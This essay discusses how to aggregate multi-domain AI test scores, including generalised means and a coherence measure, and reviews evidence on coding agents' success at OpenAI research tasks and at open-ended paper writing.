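Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, calls the ten-domain test a major improvement over narrow leaderboards but objects to weighting the domains equally. A model that scores 90% on speed and 0% on memory storage gets nine points from these two domains, the same as a model that scores 45% on each. Reynolds doubts that a system that cannot retain anything new is generally intelligent, whatever its other scores. He proposes giving more weight to abilities that many others depend on, and testing whether abilities last from one session to the next.

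Another response is to keep the equal weights but replace the ordinary average, or arithmetic mean, in which strong scores make up for weak ones. The geometric mean multiplies the n scores and takes the nth root, so one very low score pulls down the result. The harmonic mean divides n by the sum of the scores' reciprocals and penalises low scores more than the geometric mean does. The minimum counts only the worst score.

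The table compares an imaginary model that scores 60 in all ten domains with one that scores 80 in nine domains, for three possible scores in the tenth:

| Profile | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 in all ten domains | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 80 in nine, 10 in the tenth | 73 | 65 | 47 | 10 |
| 80 in nine, 1 in the tenth | 72.1 | 52 | 9 | 1 |
| 80 in nine, 0 in the tenth | 72 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

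The uneven model always ranks ahead on the arithmetic mean and always behind on the harmonic mean or the minimum. On the geometric mean, it ranks ahead if its tenth score is above about 4.5 and behind otherwise.

The choice of mean can also change the ranking of real models. On the Vals Index, Claude Fable 5.2 led Gemini 4 Neon by less than a point, even though Fable scored much lower in legal and tax work. A geometric mean with the same tests and weights puts Neon ahead, at about 68.4 to Fable's 67.4.

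All four ways of averaging belong to one family, the generalised mean:

M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p).

With p = 1 this is the arithmetic mean, and with p = −1 the harmonic mean. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and as p falls towards minus infinity it becomes the minimum. The lower p is, the less a strong domain can make up for a weak one.

In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), Fourati avoids choosing a single value of p by averaging M(p) over all values from −1 to 1:

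coherence = ½ ∫₋₁¹ M(p) dp.

An even profile scores the same on this measure as on an ordinary average, while an uneven one scores lower. For GPT-5, Fourati reports about 24%, compared with an arithmetic mean of 58%. (The domain scores in the table above add up to 57, so Fourati's inputs must have differed slightly.)

A zero in any domain severely lowers the coherence score, because M(p) is then zero for every p from −1 to 0, which is half the range. A model with perfect scores in nine domains and zero in the tenth would get about 36% for coherence, the same as a model with 36% in every domain, though few people would consider the two equally capable.

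Measures that weight low scores heavily can also hide progress. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both score zero on the geometric mean and the minimum, because neither could store long-term memories. But GPT-4 had zeros in four domains and GPT-5 in only one, an improvement that the arithmetic mean does reflect. These measures also depend heavily on how accurately testers measure the weakest domain. In the imaginary example, raising the tenth score from 0 to 1, which could take one lucky answer on a 100-question test, lifts the geometric mean from 0 to 52.

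### Must machines have every human ability?

The appropriate mean depends on how the work combines the abilities. Suppose each task needs only one ability, all ten come up equally often, and a score is the chance of success on a task of that kind. The arithmetic mean is then the share of tasks the model completes. Now suppose each task needs all ten abilities, and failing at any one means failing the task. If the failures are independent, the chance of success is the product of the ten scores, and the geometric mean ranks models in the same order. The even model would complete 0.6% of such tasks. The uneven model would complete 1.3% with a tenth score of 10, but only 0.13% with a tenth score of 1.

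Real work lies somewhere in between. Translating a letter hardly requires remembering last month's conversations, whereas running a client's account for a year does.

A stronger objection to the coherence measure is that machine abilities need not combine as human ones do. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory describes how abilities vary among people, who all have roughly the same kind of brain. A person who couldn't form new memories would struggle with almost any job. But a language model can reread a long document at the start of every session, and its harness can save notes and load them later. So although the model itself scores zero for memory storage, the product people use may do better.

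Reynolds considers such methods a way to fake persistence, but people also rely on notebooks, and nobody concludes that they have no memory. The dispute over custom harnesses on ARC-AGI-3 is much the same. A practical way to settle it would be to give a system the same job for several months and count how often it repeats a mistake after someone has corrected it. If its notes prevent most repeats, the score of zero exaggerates the weakness. If they don't, high scores in mathematics and knowledge won't make up for the weakness on that job.

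The objection also weakens the ten-domain test. If machine abilities combine differently from human ones, there is little reason to give the ten domains equal weight, and a list based on human abilities may leave out something that matters for machines but hardly varies among people. The profile is still useful without the total because it shows which abilities are weak in a model, and an employer could then decide whether the work requires them.

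### What OpenAI's agents finish without help

Records of real work avoid some of these problems, because the work itself determines which abilities are needed. On 18 November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* described how well coding agents did the tasks that the company's own researchers gave them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports these estimates:

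| Tasks | Period | Completed without human help |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours for a person | March | 23% |
| | October | 46% |
| Four to eight hours for a person | March | 13% |
| | October | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 1 August to 18 October | 79% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 1 August to 18 October | 25% |

Agents were about three times as likely to succeed at monitoring as at writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users. This is plausibly because monitoring mostly requires spotting known signs of trouble in a stream of measurements, while serving code has to be both correct and fast within a large existing system.

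The 54-point difference does not by itself prove that the agents are jagged, because the tasks in the two kinds of work were not matched for length or for how hard people find them. If monitoring requests were typically shorter, part of the difference would reflect length. The 46% is not an average of the 79% and the 25%, since it covers a different period and only tasks of two to four hours.

OpenAI had described its method in September, in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). It studied tasks that members of its research organisation had already given to coding agents, rather than a fixed test. Its records covered most of this use. OpenAI used an AI classifier to assess whether the agent had succeeded at each task, and measured difficulty by the estimated time a person would need. It left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, and its chart of success over time omitted any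 point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. The November comparison used an updated method, so the details may have changed.

Leaving out uncertain outcomes could change the success rate a lot. Suppose researchers delegate 100 tasks, 60 have a clear outcome, and the agents succeed at 28 of these. The reported rate would be 47%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 28%, if the agents failed all 40 unclear tasks, to 68%, if they succeeded at all of them. Unclear outcomes are probably more common in exploratory work than in bug fixing, so the reported rate may describe easily checked research better than the rest.

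The choice of tasks also makes the trend harder to interpret. A success rate over all delegated work is a weighted average, like an index, but its weights depend on what researchers choose to delegate. If agents always succeeded at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving tasks, and researchers delegated only these two kinds, increasing monitoring's share of the work from zero to 39% would raise the overall rate from 25% to 46% without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they assign.

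A change in the mix of tasks probably doesn't explain all of the improvement. In September, OpenAI found that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks, which should have made success harder. But researchers may also have learned which requests work well, and that would have made success easier. To separate the effect of better agents from that of better delegation, OpenAI would have to run old and new models on the same set of past tasks.

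In the six months before the September post, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, so most of those successes were not unaided. OpenAI announced in the same post that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. High-level planning remained a tiny part of what the agents did.

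### Tasks that a program can check

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. A task is verifiable if its result is easy to check, for example by running tests on a program. Open-ended tasks, such as deciding which hypothesis is worth testing or when to abandon an approach, have no such check.

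If they are right, current rankings might not show the gap. Every test in the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index has a fixed grading rule, and even the office projects of AA-Briefcase come with lists of criteria. A model could therefore lead the index without being good at deciding what to work on. One reason to expect the gap is that developers can train models more easily on tasks that a program can grade.

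The main evidence comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which used the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agent, Claude Opus 4.8 in the OpenClaw harness, had to write a paper on each question that was good enough for such a conference. For each paper, it had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional computing power for experiments and internet access. The researchers who had spent months on the original papers then reviewed the results.

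The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the human reviewers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents began with ideas close to those of the human authors, then dismissed them after tests on small, hand-picked or artificial data sets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards. The agents had other AI systems review their drafts dozens of times. The AI reviewers never recommended acceptance and found many of the faults that the human reviewers later criticised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

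A poor harness could have caused these failures, so Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. Nearly all the same problems appeared. This makes the harness a less likely explanation, though one repeat cannot rule it out.

The study covers only two papers. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach. The standard was also high, since many human researchers would not produce a NeurIPS paper in six days either. The agents' failure to use their time and money is therefore stronger evidence than the rejections. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) also answers no, based on early results from Epoch AI's InnovationEval.

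Neither result shows that the chasm is growing. Showing that would require measurements of open-ended work at several points in time. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan all worked on the study of the two papers, so their essay is not independent support for it. Comparable measurements are also scarce. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) reviewed earlier tests of long, messy, real tasks and found that almost all had at least one serious gap in method. Some lacked a definition of what was being measured, for example, and others lacked a record of when people had helped.

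Some AI-written papers have passed peer review. One of three manuscripts from the system AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold of a 2025 workshop. Intology reported that a major language conference accepted a paper by its system Zochi, though people had helped to prepare the manuscript. Kirgis and colleagues give little weight to such acceptances. Two NeurIPS committees that judged the same papers disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the successes, as with benchmark results.

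Mathematics is harder to classify. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI published a collection of mathematical results from an internal model in October, many with formal proofs that a computer can check. Finding a new proof takes originality, so these results count against the idea that models can only do routine work. But a formal proof is about as verifiable as work can be. Mistakes got through where people had to check the arguments. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after publication because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.

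The best evidence that the gap may not last comes from OpenAI's own researchers, whom the company interviewed for its November post. The Rundown AI reports that they still criticised the agents' research judgment. For GPT-6 Astra, they credited people with the ideas the company asked about. For the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, they said Codex had helped to generate key insights about pretraining, the long first stage of a model's training. Producing such insights is open-ended work, and the change came within a few months. One researcher had "no confidence" in keeping an advantage over AI in ideas. However, these are employees' accounts of their own company's product, and "helped to generate" could mean anything from supplying the central idea to doing a useful calculation.

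METR, an outside organisation that measures time horizons, estimated in an assessment published on 5 November that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. If so, AI is already useful for research as a whole, including the parts that nobody can grade automatically. But people still choose the direction of the research, and faster engineering alone could explain the gain. The assessment was not a controlled experiment, and Anthropic withheld much of the most informative evidence from publication. Later that month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that METR was finding these abilities harder to measure as they improved.

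There thus seems to be good evidence that the models of mid-2026 are weak at open-ended research, but not that this gap will last. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol are already several releases behind the leaders. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their evaluation on more papers with stronger models, and a series of such results could show whether open-ended ability is catching up. The agents' unspent budgets would be a good place to look for early progress, because researchers can check whether an agent used its available time and money without judging the quality of its paper.
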